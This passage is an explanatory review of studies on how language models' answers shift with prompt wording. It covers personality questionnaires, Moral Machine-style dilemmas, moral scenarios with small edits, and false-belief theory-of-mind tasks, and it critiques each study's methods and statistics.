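Schwager and colleagues calculated this distance for pairs of equivalent prompts with the same persona and item, then averaged the results.

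| Model | Big Five Inventory | Short Dark Triad |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.54 | 0.82 |
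| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.64 | 0.88 |

Switching between two equivalent prompts therefore typically moved the answers by between half a point and a full point. The larger Llama and Qwen models generally gave steadier answers than the smallest ones, but the smallest Ministral model was the steadiest in its family, and the larger Gemma model was less steady than the smaller one.

Changing the instruction or the option symbols affected most models' answers more than rewording the persona or the item did. Qwen models were especially sensitive to the instruction and Llama models to the symbols. Some very small models gave nearly the same answers when the researchers reworded one part of the prompt, but Schwager and colleagues don't count this as robustness, because a model like Llama-3.2-1B seems not to have processed the reworded parts at all.

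### The artefact share

The next step was to compare these effects with the effect of the persona. For one model and one item, Schwager and colleagues took all 3,125 prompts and calculated the total variation from the squared distances between them. They then grouped the prompts by one component, such as the option symbols, and measured the variation left within the groups. The share of variation that component k explains is

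R²ₖ = (total variation − variation within groups) / total variation

If the symbols made no difference, grouping by them would leave nearly all the variation inside the groups and R² would be close to 0. The artefact share compares the four components that should not matter with the persona, which should:

artefact share = ΣR²(artefacts) / (ΣR²(artefacts) + R²(persona))

Suppose the instruction explains 14 per cent of the variation, the symbols 10 per cent, the item wording 4 per cent and the persona wording 2 per cent, so these artefacts together explain 30 per cent. If the choice of persona explains another 15 per cent, the artefact share is 30/45, or 67 per cent. This share leaves out the remaining 55 per cent of the variation, which comes from combinations of components, as when a certain instruction matters only with certain symbols.

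For most of the models, the artefact share was above 50 per cent on most Big Five items. The persona had more influence in the larger models, but artefacts outweighed it on some items even at 14 billion parameters. On the Short Dark Triad, the median share was between 80 and 100 per cent in most models.

The 50 per cent line is a harsh standard because it compares four artefacts combined with one persona. If all five components had equal influence, the artefacts' share would be 80 per cent. Their share can be 60 per cent even when the persona matters more than any single artefact, for example if the persona explains 0.20 of the variation and the artefacts explain 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The Big Five results are therefore not as bad as they first appear. The Dark Triad results are bad even by the 80 per cent standard, since in most models the persona had no more influence on a typical item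 than the average artefact.

A small persona effect isn't always a fault of the model, however. Antonia's description gives no hint of whether she manipulates people, so a model that plays her perfectly might still answer the Dark Triad items much as it would for someone else. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their personas may say too little about the traits. They also list other limits:

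- The results depend on which variants they chose, and they did not try reversing the order of the options.
- They tested no large or closed models and no people.
- They read the answers from token probabilities, which can disagree with what a model writes.

Most of the models gave 10 to 15 per cent of their probability to tokens that were not valid options, which suggests trouble with the answer format. That can't fully explain the instability, because Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B gave only about 0.1 and 2 per cent to such tokens, and their answers still moved by about 0.6 points between equivalent prompts. Written answers might still be steadier.

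### Larger models, reasoning and conversation history

In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) gave the same two questionnaires to much larger models. They collected more than two million responses from models with 1 billion to 671 billion parameters, using 250 question orders and 100 paraphrases of each question. Most of the tests ran at temperature 0.

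Answers to the same question became less variable as models grew, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Tosato and colleagues call this substantial. A model would have a standard deviation of 0.3 if it answered 4 in nine runs out of ten and 5 in the other. Variation of this size could matter in the kind of case that worries the researchers, such as a therapy chatbot with millions of users, but it seems too small to support their suggestion that current models "may lack the architectural foundations" for consistent behaviour.

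Tosato and colleagues note that some of the improvement with size may also be an illusion. Larger models described themselves in more extreme terms, as very agreeable and hardly ever anxious, and answers near the end of the scale have little room to vary.

In the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing the questions produced more variation than reordering them. In the 19 smaller models, the two effects did not differ significantly. Larger models may process the exact content of an item more closely, so their greater sensitivity to paraphrasing is not necessarily a defect.

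Keeping the conversation history (the earlier questions and the model's own answers) in the prompt made the four larger models steadier and the smaller ones much less steady. The order of the questions can affect the answers only if this history is kept, so reordering the questions also changes which of its own answers the model sees before each one. Reordering is therefore a larger change than replacing "1" with "A".

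Models that reasoned before answering varied more from run to run, and GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, varied more as its reasoning effort increased. This part of the study also included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded. Tosato and colleagues attribute the extra variation to models writing a different justification each time, which leads them to a different answer. In several model families, reasoning also made models more confident in each answer, so a confident answer was not necessarily repeatable.

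But these runs used temperature 0.6, because reasoning models perform poorly at 0. Random sampling has many more chances to alter the result when a model writes hundreds of tokens before answering than when it writes a single digit. So the experiment shows that reasoning can make scores less repeatable, but not that it makes models more sensitive to wording.

Tosato and colleagues also rewrote items that seemed unsuitable for a machine, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for instance. The rewritten questionnaires were about as unstable as the originals, so the instability does not come only from items that ask about human experiences.

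*Stable Personas* (2026) found steadier self-descriptions when models played personas of high, moderate or low intensity through long conversations. Their average self-reported scores changed by 0.20 or less between the 6th and 18th turns. Observers' ratings of the high-intensity personas fell further, by 4.0 with the original text description, 3.7 with a paraphrase and 2.7 with a description based on a scale. The paraphrase hardly changed the amount of drift, which fits Schwager and colleagues' finding that persona wording was one of the weaker influences.

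Repeating a prompt is an easier test than rewording it. *PTCBENCH* (2026) gave models personality questionnaires five times under neutral conditions and found very little variation in their scores, which it interprets as a stable baseline personality. The scores shifted when the researchers added a location or an event to the prompt. Since a location is new information, some of those shifts may be reasonable.

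### A moral-dilemma experiment run again

A change in wording can change the conclusions of a published study. In the Moral Machine experiment, people decide whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto gave similar dilemmas to language models and reported that most of the models, like people, preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Oh and Demberg repeated this work with LLaMA2-7B-chat in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025) and got almost identical results. When they replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the model's apparent preferences reversed.

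The cause was partly a flaw in the original materials. Among the scenarios that compared old and young people, Case 1 favoured the old in 6,385 and the young in 2,071. A model that answered "Case 1" whatever the scenario would therefore have favoured the old about three quarters of the time, and a researcher would have recorded a moral preference. LLaMA2-7B-chat did tend to choose Case 1, but with the new labels it nearly always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer.

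Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and tested more models. The larger models, including GPT-4, still showed preferences on several dimensions, though often not the ones Takemoto had reported. The researchers then made small changes to the prompts for four open models. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed to a different scenario, not just a different label.

| Change to the original prompt | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | LLaMA3-8B | LLaMA3.1-70B |
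|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels become "(A)" and "(B)" | 53 | 38 | 36 | 20 |
| The two labels swap places | 65 | 10 | 39 | 37 |
| The two scenarios swap places | 52 | 78 | 43 | 19 |
| Double bars separate the sections | 25 | 12 | 28 | 11 |
| The instruction ends as a question | 69 | 9 | 30 | 11 |
| "Better for autonomous driving" becomes "better for you" | 14 | 11 | 36 | 14 |

Mistral-7B seems to have chosen between scenarios by their position. It usually chose the same scenario when the labels swapped places and usually switched to the other one when the scenarios swapped places. Oh and Demberg describe this as a preference for a label, but a model that always chose "Case 1" would have switched scenarios in both tests.

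The researchers used temperature 0.6, so some answers would have changed even with the same prompt, and they did not measure how many. For the 70-billion-parameter model, 11 per cent of answers changed in the version with double bars, which gives a rough upper limit on the changes due to chance. Swapping the labels changed 37 per cent, well above that limit. Across all 16 versions of the prompt, this model gave the same answer to 12.6 per cent of the dilemmas. That is poor, but random guessing would almost never produce the same answer 16 times.

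The model's stability also depends on the question. Oh and Demberg selected dilemmas in which the two groups differed in only one main respect, such as age. They counted an answer as stable only if it was the same in three versions of the prompt. Random guesses would fail this test 75 per cent of the time.

| Difference between the groups | Unstable answers from LLaMA3.1-70B |
|---|---|
| Humans or pets | 16% |
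| More people or fewer | 22% |
| Higher or lower social status | 45% |
| Fit or large people | 59% |
| Young or old | 59% |
| Men or women | 70% |

Oh and Demberg conclude that the models are not capable of moral reasoning in such dilemmas. Their figures suggest another interpretation for the largest model, which chose fairly consistently between humans and pets but almost at random between men and women. Someone who values a man's life and a woman's life equally, but has to choose, has no reason to choose the same way each time. The prompt demanded a one-word answer, so the model had no valid way to say it was indifferent. LLaMA2-13b-chat, which kept replying that it could not choose, gave so few valid answers that the researchers left it out.

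Oh and Demberg also tested whether the models could follow the format, using control questions in which the car killed people in one case and swerved to spare them in the other. With the "Case" labels, LLaMA3.1-70B chose to spare them 99 per cent of the time on average, so it understood the task. LLaMA2-7B did so 90 per cent of the time with those labels but only 51 per cent with "(A)" and "(B)", no better than guessing. Much of the smaller model's instability in the dilemmas therefore probably had nothing to do with morality. Even the larger model answered only 65 per cent of the control questions correctly in every version, and its accuracy fell to 79 per cent when the prompt listed "(B)" before "(A)".

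### Whether the versions really mean the same

These studies show over-sensitivity only if the prompt versions they compare mean the same thing, and researchers disagree about how strictly to judge that. Sclar and colleagues allowed only changes to layout. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) also allows typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms, but treats a fully paraphrased prompt as a new measuring instrument. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) excludes only changes to what the model must assess, such as an added criterion.

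Schwager and colleagues include versions that "researchers might realistically design", without claiming that their meanings are identical. If every paraphrase counted as a new instrument, no paraphrase could reveal over-sensitivity, and researchers would have to stop comparing studies that ask the same thing in different words. Schwager and colleagues point out that the most debatable changes, to the persona and the item, usually had the smallest effects. Changes to the option symbols, which carry no psychological meaning, had some of the largest effects.

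Some of their versions change the meaning. The original Antonia sometimes procrastinates on financial reviews, but one paraphrase gives her financial struggles and "the heavy weight of economic pressure". A person playing that Antonia might reasonably sound more anxious. Since persona wording had little effect on most models, these changes in meaning probably did not inflate the results much.

The instructions are a more serious concern because they had a large effect. One tells the model that it is taking part in a psychological evaluation, another asks it to match its description, and a third asks how much it agrees with a statement. Schwager and colleagues treat these instructions as equivalent almost by definition. But Salecha and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave more flattering answers when they told it that an item came from a personality test. Some of the apparent sensitivity to an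 instruction's wording may therefore be a response to its meaning.

Oh and Demberg also tested a rewording that changes the meaning, since "which case is better for you" and "which case is better for autonomous driving" are different questions. Switching between them changed only 14 per cent of LLaMA3.1-70B's answers, while swapping the labels, which leaves the choice the same, changed 37 per cent. This is good evidence of over-sensitivity, because the change that kept the meaning had the larger effect.

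Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, use a much looser definition of equivalence. They had one model write ten new versions of each of 12,000 instructions, another answer all the versions, and a third grade the answers. They call their rewriting strategies semantically equivalent, but one adds vague terms such as "roughly", which can turn a request for 500 words into a request for about 500, and another adds long passages of irrelevant background. Their main finding is that instructions with higher average grades also have steadier grades. This may simply be because the grades stop at 100, which leaves instructions that score near the top less room to vary.

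Researchers can reduce these doubts by starting with changes that clearly keep the meaning, such as reordering or relabeling the options. Paraphrases need a human check. Tosato and colleagues had a language model write theirs, and two of the researchers then checked and improved them.

### What averaging over wordings can repair

The usual remedy is to ask each question in many ways and average the answers. How much that helps depends on what the researcher wants to know.

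Generalizability theory, which *How many prompts, models, and runs?* applies to ratings by language models, asks how far a score holds under other conditions that the researcher would accept just as readily. For rankings, its main measure is

Eρ² = σ²(signal) / (σ²(signal) + σ²(error))

Eρ² is the share of variance that comes from real differences between the things being rated, counting as error only effects that change their ranking. In an invented example, a model rates essays whose real quality has a variance of 0.40, the wording adds a variance of 0.20, and random sampling adds 0.10. Ten answers to a single wording give an Eρ² of 0.40/(0.40 + 0.20 + 0.01), or 0.66. One answer to each of ten wordings gives 0.40/(0.40 + 0.02 + 0.01), or 0.93.

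A wording that raises every score by half a point doesn't change which persona ranks as the most agreeable, but it would undermine a claim that a model is more agreeable than the average person. Comparisons with human norms therefore need stricter controls for wording effects than comparisons between personas do.

Some tasks need little averaging across prompts. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), three common prompt styles, including one that asks for step-by-step reasoning, accounted for little of the variation in scores compared with other sources. This result is compatible with the personality studies because the task was different and the researchers did not change the order or labels of the options.

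Averaging also requires the right statistical test. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, had models play shoppers of different ages and occupations and say whether they would buy a product. They divided 50 paraphrases of a customer's remark about buying sneakers into two groups and tested whether the shoppers preferred one group to the other. Both groups described the same product, so a test with a 5 per cent error rate should have found a difference about 5 per cent of the time. In some conditions, standard tests found one more than 80 per cent of the time.

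Standard tests go wrong because an appealing wording attracts nearly all the simulated shoppers. The tests treat 50 shoppers as 50 independent pieces of evidence, when they may amount to little more than one. Adding shoppers makes the error worse. Helm and Priebe's alternative averages over the shoppers to get one difference for each pair of wordings. It then flips the signs of these differences at random, many times, to estimate how often chance would produce an average as large as the real one. With 50 shoppers, this test's error rate was close to the intended 5 per cent.

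They also compared ways of dividing the same number of answers among wordings. For nearly every model, 20 wordings with five answers each detected a real difference, between sneakers and boots, better than five wordings with 20 answers each. But the size and even the direction of the difference varied between models of the same family. An average over wordings describes only the model that produced it, so a researcher who wants to generalise about language models has to sample models as well.

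Averaging across wordings does not remove an error that all of them share. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, which is written for researchers who use language models to label business documents. In their demonstrations, small decisions such as how to phrase a prompt or which model to use moved the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. They recommend combining several prompts, several models and repeated runs, but warn that even highly accurate labels can bias a study if the remaining errors are related to what it investigates. For example, if a model rates longer business pitches as bolder under every wording, and well-funded founders write longer pitches, the study will link funding to boldness even if the two are unrelated. Only a comparison with trustworthy labels, such as careful human ones, would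 expose the mistake.

An average can also describe an answer the model rarely gives. GPT-3.5's stated politics flipped when Park and colleagues reversed the options, so its average would be moderate, a label it almost never chose. For similar reasons, Xie and colleagues argue that researchers should report sensitivity as a property of the model, and not just average it away. Sclar and colleagues had already asked that, instead of a single score, researchers report the range of scores across formats, which for GPT-3.5's politics would have run from one end of the scale to the other.

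## Whether answers change when a few words change the meaning

To detect under-sensitivity, researchers have to change a question's meaning while keeping most of its words, because harmless rewordings cannot reveal it. They have done this mainly with moral judgements and stories about what people believe.

### Moral scenarios with a few words changed

Schröder and colleagues took 30 of the 464 scenarios on which Dillion and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 closely matched people. They reworded each one slightly so that it described a different act, in one case by changing a single letter. In the United States, 374 people rated either the originals or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets ten times: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, which Binz and colleagues built from the Llama model. The results date from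 August 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four.

| Original act, and the change | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigned to free wrongfully convicted prisoners → rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Took a shortcut in a marathon in order to win → ran on the course | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
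| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Copied a classmate's exam answers → notes about the exam | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

People's average rating crossed zero in eight of the 30 scenarios, while GPT-4o-mini's changed but never crossed zero. Four scenarios, including the rats and the exam notes, account for just over half of the total change in GPT-4o-mini's ratings, and in two of those four its ratings changed more than people's did.

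The next table gives the average size of the change for people and for each model, along with three correlations.

| | Average change in rating | Own original ratings with own new ones | With people, originals | With people, new versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | 0.54 | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
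| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the new versions correlate at 0.53 with people's. Human ratings of the originals correlate at 0.54 with human ratings of the new versions, so a program that ignored the edits and repeated the old human averages would do as well as GPT-4o-mini. Llama and Centaur do only a little better than such a program. Centaur's extra training on human choices brought it no closer to people than Llama on this test.

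Schröder and colleagues ran a further test on Llama and Centaur, which had come closest to people. Suppose a researcher plots each scenario as a point, with its original rating on one axis and its new rating on the other. If a model responds to the edits as people do, a single straight line should fit the human points and the model's points equally well. The test, called Chow's test, compares the errors from one pooled line with the errors from two separate lines. With 30 points in each group, the formula is

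F = [(S_pooled − S_separate) / 2] / [S_separate / 56]

where S is the sum of the squared errors. The 2 is there because a second line needs its own slope and starting height, and 56 is the 60 points minus the four numbers that define two lines. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so F must be large before the improvement means anything. It was 5.47 for Llama (p = 0.007) and 6.36 for Centaur (p = 0.003), so both models did respond to the edits differently from people.

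These values of F mean that separate lines reduced the squared error by about 16 per cent for Llama and 19 per cent for Centaur. This difference is real but modest, and two groups of people from different countries might also need separate lines. The correlation between original and new ratings was significantly higher for the two GPT models than the 0.54 for people, but for Llama and Centaur the difference from people could have been due to chance. The evidence of under-sensitivity is therefore strong for the two OpenAI models. Llama and Centaur did react to the edits, and their ratings changed a little over half as much as people's did.

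More recent work suggests that models can also be insensitive to the context of a moral judgement. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models and two groups of people about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing. The doctor either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the doctor's moral character in the same order as people did, but described whistleblowers as more helpful, less self-interested and less hostile than people did. The models' ratings also changed little when Wu and Dreher switched between the stories and participant profiles of the two groups. This switch changed several things at once, so it can't show which of them the models failed to take into account.

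### Whether the models took the changes for mistakes

Some of the new scenarios look like writing mistakes. One describes a person who "rescued a tree from an injured kitten", and another a person who shuts a lift door before an elderly mosquito can get in. A helpful reader might silently correct such a sentence and rate the act the writer probably meant. Users usually want a chatbot to correct for their typing errors in this way. But if a model did so here, its rating would reflect a guess about what the writer meant, and would be weak evidence of whether the model had understood the words.

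Schröder and colleagues warned both the people and the models that some of the wording would seem bizarre, and added, "These are not errors." The warning makes it less likely that the models took the changed words for mistakes, but a model can overlook an instruction as easily as a changed word.

The typing-error explanation may work for the kitten and perhaps for the beard, but it doesn't work for the more ordinary sentences, which makes them better evidence. Running on the course during a marathon in order to win is what marathon runners do, and nobody would read it as a misprint. GPT-4o-mini still rated it −3.90, slightly worse than cheating, with almost no variation between runs. Another new scenario, in which someone always pays off debts before buying food for their children, doesn't read like a misprint either. The model rated it 3.81, while people rated it −0.32.

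The average human change of 2.20 is probably somewhat too high, because some of it may reflect confusion. People disagreed more about the new version than about the original in 28 of the 30 scenarios. For the man who stops his wife from leaving Earth or meeting aliens, the average rating was −0.06 and the standard deviation 2.47. Someone who doesn't know what to make of a sentence may well choose a number near the middle of the scale, and this would count as a large response to its meaning. Confusion is a less likely explanation for the changes in the prisoner, rat, marathon and mosquito scenarios, where people's average ratings crossed zero by more than a point.

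Asking the model to restate each scenario before rating it could separate misreading from correction. If the model wrote "shame", that would show it had corrected the sentence, whereas writing "shave" and then giving a rating of −3.8 would show it had copied the word without using it.

### The false-belief task

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. The usual test is the false-belief task, in which a character believes something that the participant knows to be untrue. Children generally begin to pass it at about age four.

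The task has two standard forms. One is unexpected transfer, as in the story about Nadia's keys. The other is unexpected contents, in which a child opens a crayon box and finds sweets. The experimenter then asks what another child, who hasn't looked inside, will think the box contains. To answer "crayons", the first child has to set aside what they have just learned.

In 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford University, gave language models written versions of two standard tests of theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside it, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 99 per cent to "chocolate" as the continuation of "She believes that the bag is full of". When the story had Sam open the bag and look inside, it gave 100 per cent to "popcorn". The model thus seemed to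 distinguish what was true from what Sam believed. Kosinski compared its performance to that of nine-year-old children and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged in language models without being designed.

According to Keller and Eisenmann, Kosinski wrote 40 items by hand so that models couldn't have memorised them. In the version he published in 2024, he tested 11 models. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) write in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that GPT-4 did best, solving 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds.

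Kosinski argued that, given his result, people should either accept that these models have a theory of mind or doubt the standard tests, along with what psychologists have concluded from them about children.

### Ullman's eight alterations

Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied within weeks with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He changed Kosinski's stories so that the character no longer had any reason to hold the false belief. He used the same GPT-3.5 model and the same method of reading the probabilities of possible continuations. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box.

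| Alteration | GPT-3.5's answer about the character's belief | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told Sam that it holds popcorn | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag with popcorn and wrote the label herself | Sam thinks it holds chocolate | 87% |
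| The containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in its first place | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers instead of in them | John thinks the cat is in its first place | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is in its first place | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in its first place | 99% |

The last alteration is the most informative because it adds almost nothing to the story, and working out what Mark thinks is no harder than working out what John thinks. GPT-3.5 gave the same answer for both, as would a model that had learned only that people in such stories look in the wrong place.

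Some of the other stories are less clear. In the phone-call version, the text still says that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, although Mark has just told him. Ullman also used only one story for each alteration and was looking for failures, so his results can't show how often GPT-3.5 would fail on altered stories in general.

He argues that a few failures can outweigh many successes. Suppose a machine correctly answers a hundred questions such as 3 × 7 but fails completely on 213 × 261. Nobody would give it 99 per cent for multiplication, because a machine that had learned to multiply could do both. The argument works best if an altered story is no harder than the original. If the altered story requires an extra step, the machine may fail because of that step.

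GPT-3.5 could also be over-sensitive on the same story. Making the bag transparent had not changed its answer to one of Ullman's questions, but an extra space changed its answer to another. In this second version, Sam is delighted to have found the transparent bag and loves eating whatever is in it. The model favoured "popcorn", the right answer, by 58 per cent to 36. An earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite, an error Ullman traced to an extra space before "Sam finds the bag". With that space, the model favoured "chocolate" by 53 per cent to 39.

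Ullman also rejects Kosinski's dilemma. He thinks a test can be valid for children and still tell us little about a machine, because people judge minds by what probably produced the answers as well as by the answers themselves. For example, it is rude to ignore a shop assistant who says "have a nice day", but not to ignore a recording triggered by a door sensor. Sühr and colleagues make a similar point about personality tests.

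### Why GPT-4 got the transparent container wrong

Natalie Shapira and others later tested altered versions of Kosinski's stories systematically and found that GPT-4 also failed when the container was transparent. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right only 18.8 per cent of the time in these cases. Guessing between the two options would have been right half the time, so the models consistently tended to give the answer that matched the label rather than making random errors.

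In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tried to find out which step the models were missing. In their stories, a container of ice cream is labelled "jam". Anna reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to say which food she loves. If the container is transparent, she must be pleased about the ice cream. Pi and colleagues spelled out one inference at a time and measured how much each addition helped. They used 14 scenarios and collected 20 answers to each version from each model.

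| What the story says | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22% | 20% |
| The container is see-through | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the transparent container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
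| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | – | 27% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | – | 56% |

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. Saying that Anna looked at the container helped a little. Saying that she recognised the contents raised GPT-4's score to about the 90 per cent it had achieved on Kosinski's unaltered stories of this kind. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 failed to infer that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it.

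By the time they added the last two versions, OpenAI had withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 they had used. These versions were meant to rule out two other explanations. One was that any extra sentence might weaken the label's influence by putting more distance between the label and the question. But when the extra sentence said that Anna recognised the label, GPT-4 scored only 27 per cent. The other was that mentioning any mental state might help. Saying that she visualised the contents did raise accuracy to 56 per cent, but that is still far below 90 per cent, and it may even be a reasonable result, since someone who has just read "jam" could visualise jam.

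Pi and colleagues also argue that GPT-4 wasn't relying only on resemblance to stories in its training text. The added sentences more than quadrupled its accuracy without making the stories any more like Kosinski's originals. A critic could reply that "recognises what is inside" nearly gives the answer away, since the model only has to infer that Anna is pleased about what she recognised. But GPT-4 still had to set the label aside to make that inference, which it hadn't done in the other versions.

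The failure is more serious if the missing step is part of theory of mind. If the step is general knowledge about containers, GPT-4 may have been able to reason about beliefs but lacked a fact it needed. Pi and colleagues say that knowing what others can see and recognise is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind, and they describe the models as doing something "more sophisticated than pattern matching, but less robust than human ToM". They also mention that James Strachan and colleagues found that people did relatively poorly on the transparent version. Failing this one alteration therefore doesn't show that a model differs from a person.

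### Reasoning models and new stories

By 2025, developers could have trained their models on Ullman's paper, which prints every altered story in full. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) therefore uses a new story for each of his alterations. In one, Jake finds a see-through cardboard box that is labelled "nike shoes" but contains toys. In another, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school.

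The researchers tested four reasoning models: GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini. Newer models have since replaced these too. Claude was the only one whose reasoning they could switch off, so they tested it with and without it. An answer earned full marks if it and its explanation were both right, and half marks if the explanation came close or the model corrected itself when asked why. The table shows the average score on the two questions for each of seven alterations.

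| Alteration | Claude, reasoning on | Claude, reasoning off | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent box with a wrong label | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| A sign the character cannot read | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A friend has told him what is inside | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| He filled and labelled the box himself | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Object moved between transparent containers | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
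| Object moved from on top of one thing to another | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The mover phones to say what he will do | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Claude scored 100 per cent with reasoning and 70 per cent without it on five of the seven alterations. On the classic false-belief stories it scored 100 per cent either way, so a researcher who had used only those stories would have concluded that reasoning made no difference.

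In one story, Jake puts toys in a box, closes it, writes a label and then reads "nike shoes" on it. Without reasoning, Claude wrongly answered that Jake would believe the box held shoes because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked "Why?", it reversed its answer and pointed out that Jake had packed the box himself. De Haan and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the model could already solve the problem but didn't reliably find the solution. They conclude that reasoning makes models more robust without giving them a fundamentally new way to think about other minds.

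The results fit that conclusion but are weak evidence for it. Claude's advantage with reasoning was three marks out of ten, based on one story per alteration. Claude with reasoning switched off also differs from the base model it was built on, as the researchers acknowledge, so the comparison can't show what training in reasoning added. Asking "Why?" may also have acted as a hint, since users who ask it often doubt the answer.

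De Haan and colleagues suggest that nearly every model failed two of the alterations because a reader has to picture the room to see that the object is in plain view, which is much harder to work out from words alone. But the stories may be at fault. In Ullman's version with the cat on top of the containers, John looks around the room when he comes back. In the new version, Adu only enters the room, and the text adds that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. The model must then complete a sentence about where Adu "will look for" the flower. A person could reasonably answer that he would start with the chest, where he left it. De Haan and colleagues didn't give the stories to people, so we can't tell from this study whether the answers that scored zero were wrong.

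Some of the other questions are awkwardly worded too. One story about Jake is followed by "Jake is a shoe enthusiast, he is delighted to find it. True/False?" DeepSeek R1 alternated between reading this as part of the story and reading it as a claim to judge. The distinction matters because knowing that Jake is delighted gives a different clue about his beliefs from knowing only that he might be.

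Claude may also have given its answer about the flower because it recognised a familiar story. In its reasoning, it listed the events correctly, but then called the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look where he had left the flower. De Haan and colleagues don't think recognition of the test explains the models' performance in general, because it couldn't account for their improvement on other kinds of task. That is a fair argument about the models' successes, but recognising the story could still have led to this particular answer. Pi and colleagues' method could help separate this explanation from the difficulty of picturing the room. If researchers added to the story that Adu saw the flower on the suitcase and Claude still answered "chest", that difficulty couldn't explain the answer.

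### Stories in which the character is right

Test designers can also mix false-belief stories with stories in which the character's belief is true, perhaps because the character stays in the room and watches someone move the object. Like the control version of the story about Nadia, these stories reveal whether a model always names the object's original location.

De Haan and colleagues reproduce results of this kind that Hyunwoo Kim and others had collected on *ParaphrasedToMi*, a reworded set of stories modelled on the classic task. Users can choose how much effort several of the models spend on reasoning.

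| Model | False-belief questions correct | True-belief questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

With more reasoning, o3-mini became almost perfect on false-belief stories but much worse on true-belief ones, and its average stayed at about 64 per cent. It apparently answered more often that a character was mistaken, without getting better at distinguishing false beliefs from true ones. If each false-belief story had a matching true-belief story, o3-mini could have answered both correctly in at most 62.5 per cent of pairs at low effort and 28.5 per cent at high effort.

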